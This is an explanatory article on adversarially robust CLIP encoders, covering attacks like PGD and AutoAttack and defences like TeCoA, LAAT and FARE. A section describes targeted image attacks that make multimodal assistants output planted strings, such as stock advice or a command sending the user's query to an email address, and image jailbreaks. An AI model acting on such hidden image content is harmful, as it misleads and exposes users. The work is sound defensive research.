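# Adversarially robust CLIP and other contrastive language-image vision encoders

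## What is CLIP, and why can a tiny change to an image defeat it?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI released in 2021. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and a matching caption get similar embeddings. People use CLIP to label photographs, to search image collections with a typed phrase and to build image generators. The image network, called the vision encoder, is also part of many multimodal language models, which take images as well as text.

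OpenAI published the weights of CLIP's vision encoder, and anyone who has them can compute a change to an image that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the image's embedding completely wrong. Researchers have studied the same weakness in ordinary image classifiers for more than a decade. Adversarially robust CLIP models are versions of CLIP whose vision encoder was given extra training to resist such altered images, or was trained differently from the start. How these models work and how much they protect depend on arithmetic inside CLIP.

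### Two encoders and one space

OpenAI's researchers described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI collected the training data from the web by running 500,000 search queries and keeping up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each, which gave 400 million pairs. Hessel and colleagues used a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32. Its vision encoder cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, processes them through 12 layers and outputs 512 numbers. The text encoder also outputs 512 numbers, so the two outputs lie in the same space. Most work on robust CLIP uses a larger version, ViT-L/14, with patches 14 pixels wide.

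CLIP measures the similarity of two embeddings by their cosine, the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\langle u,v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Training proceeds in batches of N image-caption pairs. For each batch the computer works out the cosine of every image with every caption, which fills an N-by-N table with the true pairs on the diagonal. The contrastive loss rewards large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere. Write φ for the vision encoder, ψ for the text encoder, and x and y for images and captions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, give the loss in essentially this form:

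$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(y_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(y_k))/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(y_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(\phi(x_k),\psi(y_i))/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. The loss multiplies each cosine by 1/τ, so the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences between cosines. Training adjusts τ along with the weights, and OpenAI's researchers capped 1/τ at 100.

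This loss only requires a true pair to score higher than the other pairs in the batch, not to be close in any absolute sense. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that the loss is already almost zero once every image's nearest neighbour is its own caption, even if all the images sit far from all the captions. In CLIP's space, images do occupy one region and texts another, with a gap between them. As a result, cosSimilarities between images and texts are low. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one and generally found values from roughly 0 to 0.4, so right and wrong captions both score within a narrow range.

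### Labelling images without training

Zero-shot classification turns this similarity measure into a classifier. The user writes one short text per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and runs each through the text encoder. For a new image x, the predicted class is the one whose text has the highest cosine with the image:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{k}\ \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$$

where t_k is the text for class k. Nobody has to train anything on labelled pictures of dogs, and a new class costs one more line of text. To get probabilities, the program multiplies the cosines by the learned factor, here 100, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum.

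Suppose an image has cosine similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with three class texts. Multiplying by 100 gives 28, 25 and 20, and the softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. The table also shows what happens when the first cosine falls by 0.02 and the second rises by 0.02.

| Class text | Cosine | Probability | Cosine after the shift | Probability after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
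| A photo of a dog | 0.28 | 0.952 | 0.26 | 0.269 |
| A photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.731 |
| A photo of a truck | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.0007 |

The label changes from dog to wolf, although the image has turned only about 1.2 degrees away from the dog text and 1.2 degrees towards the wolf text. The 95% probability didn't indicate how easily the label could change, because it came mostly from the factor of 100, which raises the leading class's probability without widening its lead in similarity.

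Some of this fragility appears even without an attacker. Chowers and colleagues found that rewording the caption template without changing its meaning can lower such models' accuracy by more than 6%. They also proved, under certain assumptions about the geometry, that a wider gap between the image and text regions makes the output more likely to change when embeddings shift. Moving one region towards the other after training made many real models more stable without reducing clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). However, their tests used random noise, rounded-off embeddings and reworded captions, whereas an attacker changes the pixels and deliberately chooses the most damaging direction.

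### The attacker's budget

Any claim about robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do. Work on CLIP nearly always uses the ℓ∞ constraint. An altered image z is allowed if no pixel value differs from the original x by more than a fixed amount, the perturbation radius ε:

$$\|z-x\|_\infty=\max_j|z_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon$$

Pixel values in a normal image file run from 0 to 255, so researchers write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 2/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 118 to 122, and the attacker may change every value in the image at once. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judged such changes completely imperceptible at 2/255, but thought that a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255. The constraint is a convenient but crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves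 it looking the same but can change pixel values by far more than ε.

So small a budget can be enough because the effects of many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, 2/255 is about 0.0078. Suppose that the lead of dog over wolf in the table responds to each value with a slope of only 0.000034. If the attacker moves every value by 0.0078 in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead falls by 0.04, from +0.03 to −0.01, and the label flips. Random noise of the same size would typically change the lead by only about 0.0001, because its effects mostly cancel. The attacker therefore needs the sign of each slope, which the gradient gives. This is the same kind of derivative that trains a network, taken with respect to the pixels instead of the weights.

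Real networks are not linear, so the slopes change as the image changes, and a good attack recomputes them many times. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack for the field. It starts at the original image or at a random point near it, and repeats

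$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

Here L is the loss for the true label y, θ the model's weights, and α the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed radius back to the edge of that radius.

PGD's results depend heavily on the step size α. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD (Auto-PGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. APGD starts with a large step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far.

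Croce and Hein found a second way for PGD to fail. When a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. The attack then stalls, and the model looks robust when it is merely confident. CLIP can easily become this confident because it multiplies its cosines by 100. Croce and Hein's alternative loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the top class's lead over the second class by its lead over the third. Multiplying the cosines by 100 doesn't change this ratio, which is 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375 in the worked example.

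AutoAttack combines four attacks so that a weakness in one matters less. Two are versions of APGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a targeted form of DLR loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack only queries the model, without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Many CLIP papers run only the two APGD attacks to save time. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attacks. Because a better attack might fool the model on more images, this figure can only be too high.

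### What happens to CLIP without a defence

Attacks at ε = 2/255 reduce undefended CLIP's accuracy to about 0%. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 model on 14 datasets with the two APGD attacks, running each for 100 steps. On clean images, the model correctly labelled 74.9% of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged 73.1% on the other 13 datasets. Under attack at 2/255, it scored 0.0% on 13 of the 14 datasets and 0.1% on the other, a set of sketches. At 4/255, it scored zero on all 14. Wang and colleagues also measured zero accuracy at 4/255 on all six datasets they attacked.

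PCAM, a set of tissue scans, is one of the datasets on which CLIP's accuracy falls to 0.0% under attack. It has only two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%, and CLIP scores just 52.0% on clean images. The attacker moves the embedding closer to the wrong class every time, whereas an encoder that had lost all information about the image would still be right about half the time.

Attacks do not always reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that undefended CLIP averages 2.69% accuracy under AutoAttack across 15 datasets. Accuracy was 0.00% on ten of them and highest on STL10, an easy ten-class dataset, at 16.23%. A classifier this inaccurate would be unusable in the presence of an attacker, and no published result suggests that ordinary CLIP has any useful resistance to attack.

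### From CLIP to a multimodal language model

The weakness would matter less if CLIP only sorted photographs. LLaVA, an open multimodal language model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, shows how it spreads. LLaVA has three parts: CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision encoder, a small connecting layer called a projection, and the language model Vicuna. The text encoder drops out. The encoder g turns the image X into a grid of vectors Z, and a matrix W converts each of them into a vector H of the size that Vicuna uses for words:

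$$H=W\cdot Z,\qquad Z=g(X)$$

The language model receives these image vectors in one sequence with the words of the user's question, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, works the same way but takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a variant with 576 image vectors, one per patch, in which the projection expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 5,120.

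Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. In the first stage, they trained only W on 595,000 image-caption pairs so that the language model could use the image vectors. In the second, they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats this arrangement as a minimal template for such systems. A frozen CLIP encoder with a learned connection is also common in other systems.

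So nothing after the encoder has access to the pixels. If the 576 vectors describe a different scene, the language model will write fluently about that scene and cannot recover the original. Many products also use the same public encoder file, so an attacker can prepare an image on one system and use it against another. *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context* (Mao and Yang, 2023) called CLIP "a single point of failure" for the models LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP.

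Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another multimodal language model, which uses the same CLIP encoder but a different language model and a different way of connecting the two. They made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score on the CIDEr scale, where higher is better, fell from 115.5 on clean images to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The shared encoder is the obvious explanation. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) also concluded that attacks do their damage mainly through the vision encoder, even when the attacker computes gradients through the whole system. The argument is somewhat weaker for models whose makers retrain the encoder along with the rest, because two such models no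 longer have identical encoders.

### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker can gain little from a classifier beyond a wrong label, but a multimodal language model writes free text, which gives the attacker more outputs to target. Malik and colleagues express the attacks in terms of the model's loss L for an image x, a prompt p and an answer y. The loss is low when the model gives that answer a high probability.

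In an untargeted attack the attacker wants any wrong output, and looks for the change δ that makes the correct answer as improbable as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,p,y)$$

Success here is a matter of degree, so researchers measure how far caption scores or question-answering accuracy fall.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular output and minimises the loss for that text instead. The target strings that Schlarmann and colleagues tried included an instruction to sell one's stocks, a link to a website and a command that would send the user's query to an email address. The victim is a user who finds the picture and asks an assistant about it, so the change must be invisible. A targeted attack is also harder than spoiling a caption, because the model has to produce the whole string. Schlarmann and colleagues ran APGD for 10,000 steps and found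 the attack much less successful with 500.

In an image jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The image doesn't have to look natural because the user isn't trying to deceive anyone with it, so the radius can be much larger. Schlarmann and colleagues tested jailbreaks at up to 64/255, about a quarter of a pixel's full range, and other work sets no limit. A defence built for invisible changes therefore applies directly to the first two aims but much less directly to jailbreaks.

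### Training against the attack

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those altered images. In practice, the computer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch, updates the weights, and then attacks the updated weights on the next batch. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with these extra passes through the network, training often takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as normal. This explains why the first robust CLIP models started from OpenAI's trained weights.

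If training solved the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change could produce a higher one. PGD only approximates the solution, but Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good. When they started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from datasets of small images and is not a proof. Even on those datasets, the protection was partial. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

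CLIP is also harder to defend than a conventional classifier because its users write their own classes, and nobody can run adversarial training on all of them. A conventional classifier has a fixed list of classes, so its makers can train it against attacks on exactly those. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) describes the resulting problem of how to train on a small amount of data and obtain robustness on tasks outside it. Researchers usually fine-tune CLIP on attacked images from one dataset, such as ImageNet, then attack it on datasets not used in the fine-tuning. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also follows this procedure.

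"Zero-shot robustness" means accuracy under those attacks on tasks that the robust training did not include. For example, an encoder trained to resist attacks on ImageNet's animals and household objects might be tested on altered satellite photographs or pictures of aircraft models, without having trained on adversarial examples of either. "Zero-shot" describes only the robust training. CLIP's original 400 million web images may well have included similar pictures, and the attacker knows all the new class texts and uses them to alter each image.

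## How does fine-tuning against class names make CLIP robust?

Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images from one dataset is computationally feasible, but ordinary adversarial training ruins CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) call this a catch-22 in *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, because without adversarial training the model is open to attack. Their partial solution, introduced in December 2022, is TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which trains the vision encoder on attacked images, using CLIP's own text embeddings of the class names as targets.

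### Why ordinary labels damage CLIP

An ordinary classifier ends in a layer with one list of learned weights per class. Its labels are one-hot (1 for the right class and 0 for every other), so the label for a lion is as different from the label for a tiger as from the label for a table. Because adversarial training can change both the encoder and this last layer, any arrangement of the image embeddings that separates the training classes gives a low loss, wherever the matching text embeddings lie in CLIP's space.

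This training does not use the text encoder, so the image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, calls this a collapse of the joint embedding space. The encoder may then resist attacks on the classes it trained on, but it cannot reliably recognise a class that a user types in later, even without an attack.

### One step of TeCoA

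Before training starts, the program computes a text embedding for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, as in zero-shot classification. These embeddings stay fixed from then on. Each training step has three parts:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each one with a few steps of PGD, looking for the allowed change that most reduces the probability of the right class.
2. It computes the cosine of each attacked image's embedding with all 1,000 text embeddings, and from these the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the right class has a high probability.
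3. It updates the vision encoder to lower that loss. The text encoder doesn't change.

With φ, ψ and t_k as before, the loss for an image z with label y is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

and the whole procedure is the min-max problem of adversarial training:

$$\phi_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi,z,y_i)$$

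This loss is almost the same as the image-to-text half of CLIP's original contrastive loss, with the class texts in place of the other captions in the batch. It is also an ordinary classifier's loss, except that the last layer consists of frozen text embeddings. The image encoder therefore has to learn to map attacked images of lions close to CLIP's existing embedding of the word "lion".

Fine-tuning against class names might also protect classes outside the training data, because CLIP's text encoder puts related words near each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. A model that has learned to keep attacked images of tables and lions near the right texts should also place attacked images of chairs and tigers roughly correctly, since "chair" lies close to "table" and "tiger" close to "lion". The argument gives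 less reason to expect protection for satellite photographs or tissue scans, which have no close relatives among ImageNet's classes.

### Does the temperature matter?

The original TeCoA loss in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* divides each cosine by the temperature τ, as CLIP's own training does. Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss without τ, perhaps only to keep the notation short.

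The temperature doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it changes which classes the attack and the training concentrate on. In the earlier example, a dog picture has cosines of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.20 with the dog, wolf and truck texts, and an attack shifts them to 0.26, 0.27 and 0.20. The gradient of the loss weights each wrong class by its probability, so the ratio of the wolf's probability to the truck's gives the relative push towards each.

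| Loss | Before the attack | After the attack | Push towards wolf : truck at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines multiplied by 100 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 148 : 1 |
| Plain cosines | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.05 : 1 |

With the factor of 100, the attack pushes the image towards the most similar wrong class, and the loss rises steeply as that class gets close to overtaking the right one. With plain cosines, the attack pushes the image away from the dog text and about equally towards everything else, and the loss barely changes when the predicted label does. The loss also can't come near zero, because even if an embedding had a cosine of 1 with its own class and 0 with the other 999, the softmax would give the right class a probability of only 0.27%. Omitting τ from the formula would therefore produce a noticeably different model.

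### The first results

The original experiments used CLIP's small ViT-B/32 model and a perturbation radius of 1/255, half the smaller of the two radii that Schlarmann and colleagues later used. Training ran for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet, with two PGD steps per image. Mao and colleagues posted these results as the first entries in a public defence challenge:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
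|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a defence | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA with visual prompts | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA with full fine-tuning | 55.97% | 38.18% |

The second and fourth rows both show fine-tuned encoders, but the training loss differs. Ordinary adversarial training lowered CLIP's clean accuracy by 46 points and raised its robust accuracy by only 4. TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by less than 9 points and raised robust accuracy by almost 32. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports a similar average improvement of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets. The comparison is strong evidence that ordinary adversarial training destroys the link to text.

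This is weaker evidence that TeCoA makes CLIP safe to use. The attacks were mild. Undefended CLIP still scored 6.57% under them, whereas it scores essentially zero when the perturbation size is 2/255. Even so, the best model lost about a third of its remaining accuracy when attacked. The average also includes ImageNet, where the model had trained on attacked images of the same classes it was tested on.

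The training settings also matter. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA with 10 PGD steps instead of two, for two epochs instead of 10, and with the AdamW optimiser instead of SGD. They reasoned that a short training run may need stronger attacks to compensate. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that these settings work better and uses them for TeCoA in all its experiments. The revised settings need no more computation per model than the original ones. If each PGD step and each weight update counts as one pass through the network, the original recipe makes 30 passes per training image and the revised one makes 22. For the larger ViT-L/14 model, Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

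As a result, "TeCoA" in a later paper often means the retrained version, whose scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

### Training a prompt instead of the encoder

The third row of the table comes from visual prompt tuning, which leaves all of OpenAI's CLIP weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra inputs that go into the encoder with every image. These inputs can be a pattern added to the pixels or extra vectors placed alongside the vectors for the image patches.

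Mao and colleagues' example command for this method sets the prompt size to 100. Each internal vector in ViT-B/32 has 768 numbers, so 100 extra vectors add 76,800 trainable numbers, less than a thousandth of the encoder's roughly 88 million weights. A user could keep one copy of CLIP and add the prompt only when attacks are likely.

*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* also tests its method with visual prompts, because adversarially fine-tuning the whole encoder is resource-intensive. Visual prompts mainly reduce memory and storage, however. Each PGD step still runs forwards and backwards through the entire encoder to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and these steps account for most of the computation in adversarial training.

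Whether full fine-tuning or prompts work better depends on the loss. With TeCoA's text targets, full fine-tuning beat prompts by 6 points of robust accuracy and 3 points of clean accuracy. Without text guidance, *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* found that prompts did better, probably because a prompt can't move the embeddings very far. This limit protects CLIP's existing knowledge when the loss doesn't use the texts, but only makes it harder to learn to resist attacks when the loss already holds the embeddings in place.

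Prompt tuning has since become its own line of research. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) lists it as one of three main kinds of defence for CLIP, alongside adversarial fine-tuning and defences applied at test time.

### LAAT and the crowded text embeddings

Li and colleagues proposed another way to train against class names, called LAAT (Language-driven, Anchor-based Adversarial Training). It uses CLIP's text encoder but not its vision encoder. Instead, a separate image network trains on attacked images, using the text embeddings of the class names, scaled to length 1, as fixed targets, or anchors.

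Their first attempts hardly worked. They trained a small network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny pictures in 100 classes, by maximising the cosine between each attacked image and its anchor. After 200 epochs, its accuracy was still far below that of the same network trained with artificial anchors spaced as far apart as possible. The artificial anchors have an average cosine of about zero with one another, while CLIP's anchors for the same 100 classes average between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the version of CLIP. Even random sentences from Wikipedia had high cosines with one another.

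When anchors are close together, an attacker doesn't have to move an image embedding as far to change its predicted class. The average cosine between anchors from the ViT-B/16 text encoder is 0.761, which corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees. If two anchors are that far apart, an image embedding exactly on one of them is only about 20 degrees from the boundary between them. The artificial anchors avoid this problem but carry no meaning, so a network trained on them can't recognise a new class from its name.

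LAAT's solution is to spread CLIP's anchors out while keeping related classes close together. Picture the anchors as a cluster of points on a globe. The program rotates the globe until the centre of the cluster is at the north pole, then measures each anchor's angle from the pole, φ_i, and the largest of these angles, φ_0. It stretches all the angles in proportion, so that the farthest anchor lands on the equator:

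$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\phi_i}{\phi_0}$$

For example, if the farthest anchor was 45 degrees from the pole, one at 30 degrees moves to 60. The anchors keep their compass directions. The program doesn't stretch them past the equator, because anchors on opposite sides would begin to approach each other in the other hemisphere. It then rotates the globe back. For new classes, it reuses the rotation and stretching factor computed from the training classes. With the ViT-B/16 text encoder, the average cosine on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.761 to 0.195.

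LAAT also replaces the simple cosine target with a cross-entropy loss like TeCoA's, but deliberately omits the temperature. An image then only has to be closer to its own anchor than to the others. LAAT also adds a smoothness term that encourages high cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image's clean and attacked versions. This term needs no labels, so it may help on classes outside the training data.

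Li and colleagues tested these parts on a small network, using a version of CIFAR-100 with separate training and test classes. The network chose among five unfamiliar classes at a time, so guessing would score 20%. The attack radius was 8/255.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP anchors, cosine target | 41.91% | 27.91% |
| With expanded anchors | 46.98% | 32.71% |
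| With cross-entropy loss as well | 54.02% | 37.69% |
| With the smoothness term as well | 55.60% | 40.12% |

Each addition improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and changing the loss helped about as much as spreading out the anchors. After the loss changed, accuracy rose even though the average cosine similarity between images and their correct anchors fell from 0.455 to 0.205. Evidently, an image's similarity to the correct text mattered less than how much it exceeded the image's similarity to the wrong texts.

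To compare their method with TeCoA, Li and colleagues trained larger networks on ImageNet and attacked them at radius 8/255 on ten other datasets. They also fine-tuned CLIP at the same radius using TeCoA's released code. Both columns below are for ViT-B/32 networks.

| Dataset | TeCoA, robust accuracy | LAAT, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 (ten common objects) | 1.46% | 41.12% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 2.97% | 34.43% |
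| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.28% | 20.31% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures) | 0.00% | 6.64% |
| DTD (textures) | 1.89% | 4.59% |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.14% | 4.30% |
| Average of all ten datasets | 1.7% | 19.9% |

LAAT leads by a large margin, but its results on textures and scenes are weak, which fits the idea that robustness transfers mainly to classes resembling those in the training data. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difference between these datasets and ImageNet, and to the low resolution of CIFAR-100.

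The comparison is weaker evidence about which kind of text target is better. TeCoA's code came with settings for a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the radius tested here, while LAAT followed a recipe for training robust vision networks. Li and colleagues suggest that crowded anchors may explain TeCoA's failure at large radii. However, they got this idea from slow training with the simple cosine target, whereas TeCoA's loss already compares classes with one another and uses its temperature to magnify small differences. Their step-by-step test adds cross-entropy only after the anchors are spread out, so it doesn't measure how much crowding hurts a loss like TeCoA's.

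LAAT also discards what CLIP's vision encoder learned from 400 million captioned images, and its new image network can't directly replace that encoder in LLaVA. TeCoA at least starts from the encoder that models like LLaVA already use.

Later methods outperform both of these early approaches. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared eight ways of fine-tuning CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, and TeCoA had the lowest clean accuracy on most of the datasets. This is partly because TeCoA's loss controls only the cosine similarities between image embeddings and the training classes' texts, so the embeddings' lengths and their relation to all other texts can change.

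## How can CLIP be made robust without labels and stay interchangeable with the original?

In February 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues introduced FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which uses neither labels nor texts. It trains CLIP's vision encoder to give an attacked image almost the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean image. The goal is an encoder that users can substitute for OpenAI's without retraining the rest of the system.

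### Two objections to TeCoA

TeCoA's loss doesn't control how image embeddings relate to texts other than ImageNet's class names, and the results suggest that the encoder specialises in ImageNet. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA at a radius of 2/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from the original CLIP's 74.9% to 80.2%, but accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1% on a dataset of car models and from 79.2% to 51.8% on a dataset of flower species.

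The other objection is that TeCoA's loss ignores the length of the embeddings. The loss depends only on cosines, so multiplying each image's embedding by a different positive number would change neither the loss nor zero-shot classification. But a multimodal language model uses the vectors at their full length. In LLaVA's first version, where a single matrix W connects the image encoder to the language model, doubling the vectors Z also doubles the vectors H = W·Z that the language model receives, and it has never trained on inputs of that size. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connecting layer could correct the lengths, but they see no easy solution to the distortion relative to other texts.

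### One distance for two purposes

A robust replacement has to satisfy two conditions. Its embedding of a clean image x should be close to the original encoder's, so that the rest of the system receives familiar inputs. Its embedding of any allowed altered image z should also be close to its embedding of x. If both conditions hold, the new embedding of z is close to the original embedding of x, so FARE minimises the largest squared distance between these two:

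$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training, φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original, and x + δ is the altered image z. The clean image x is one of the allowed images, so the maximum is at least the squared distance between φ(x) and φ_Org(x). A small loss therefore guarantees compatibility on that clean image. It also guarantees stability, because if every φ(z) is within r of φ_Org(x), then every φ(z) is within 2r of φ(x).

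The squared distance also addresses the objection about length. For any two vectors u and v,

$$\|u-v\|^2=(\|u\|-\|v\|)^2+2\|u\|\,\|v\|\,(1-\cos(u,v))$$

The first term measures the difference in length, and the second measures the difference in direction. TeCoA's loss has no equivalent of the first term.

For each batch, the program embeds the clean images with the original encoder. It then runs PGD to find altered images whose embeddings from the new encoder are as far from the original embeddings as possible, and updates the new encoder to reduce these distances. On the first batch, the attack has to start from a random point near each image, because the two encoders are still identical and the distance has a gradient of zero at the clean image.

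FARE's attack uses no text, but it still reduces an image's similarity to its text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet images. Clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 with their class text and 0.313 with a detailed caption. TeCoA's attack lowered these to 0.120 and 0.203, and FARE's to 0.170 and 0.157. FARE's attack does less damage than TeCoA's to the match with the class text but more to the match with the detailed caption, which may explain why FARE's protection extends to other tasks.

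### Training settings

FARE can train on any images, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet without its labels to compare it fairly with TeCoA. They trained with the same settings as their retrained TeCoA, running two epochs with batches of 128 images and 10 PGD steps of size 1/255 per image. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this took about 28 million passes through the network, or 0.2% of the 12.8 billion in OpenAI's original training, which went through 400 million images 32 times.

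The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, affects how much of CLIP's original performance is preserved. In trials on the smaller ViT-B/32 model, a rate ten times higher added about 5 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet but lowered average clean accuracy on other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate. The superscripts in their model names indicate the training radius, which is 2/255 for FARE² and TeCoA² and 4/255 for FARE⁴ and TeCoA⁴.

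They then measured how far each encoder's embeddings were from the original CLIP's embeddings of the same clean images. The table gives the mean squared distance over 500 ImageNet images that weren't in the training set, with attacks at 4/255.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
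| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's embeddings are far from the original CLIP's even on clean images, and an attack adds relatively little to that distance. FARE⁴'s embeddings are much closer, but more than half of their squared distance under attack is already present on clean images, so FARE gives up some compatibility to gain stability.

FARE's loss also leaves out the vectors that LLaVA uses. CLIP's vision encoder produces one vector for each image patch and a summary vector, called the class token, from which it computes the image's embedding. The loss uses only the class token, while LLaVA uses patch vectors from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the vectors, but this took more memory and computation without improving the results. In experiments, FARE encoders still preserved more of LLaVA's and OpenFlamingo's clean performance than TeCoA encoders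 did, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### A bound on the change in similarity

Keeping embeddings close to the originals should also preserve zero-shot classification, and Schlarmann and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. Let u be the original embedding of an image, v its new embedding and t the embedding of any text. Then

$$|\cos(v,t)-\cos(u,t)|\le\min\left(\frac{2}{\|u\|},\frac{2}{\|v\|}\right)\|v-u\|$$

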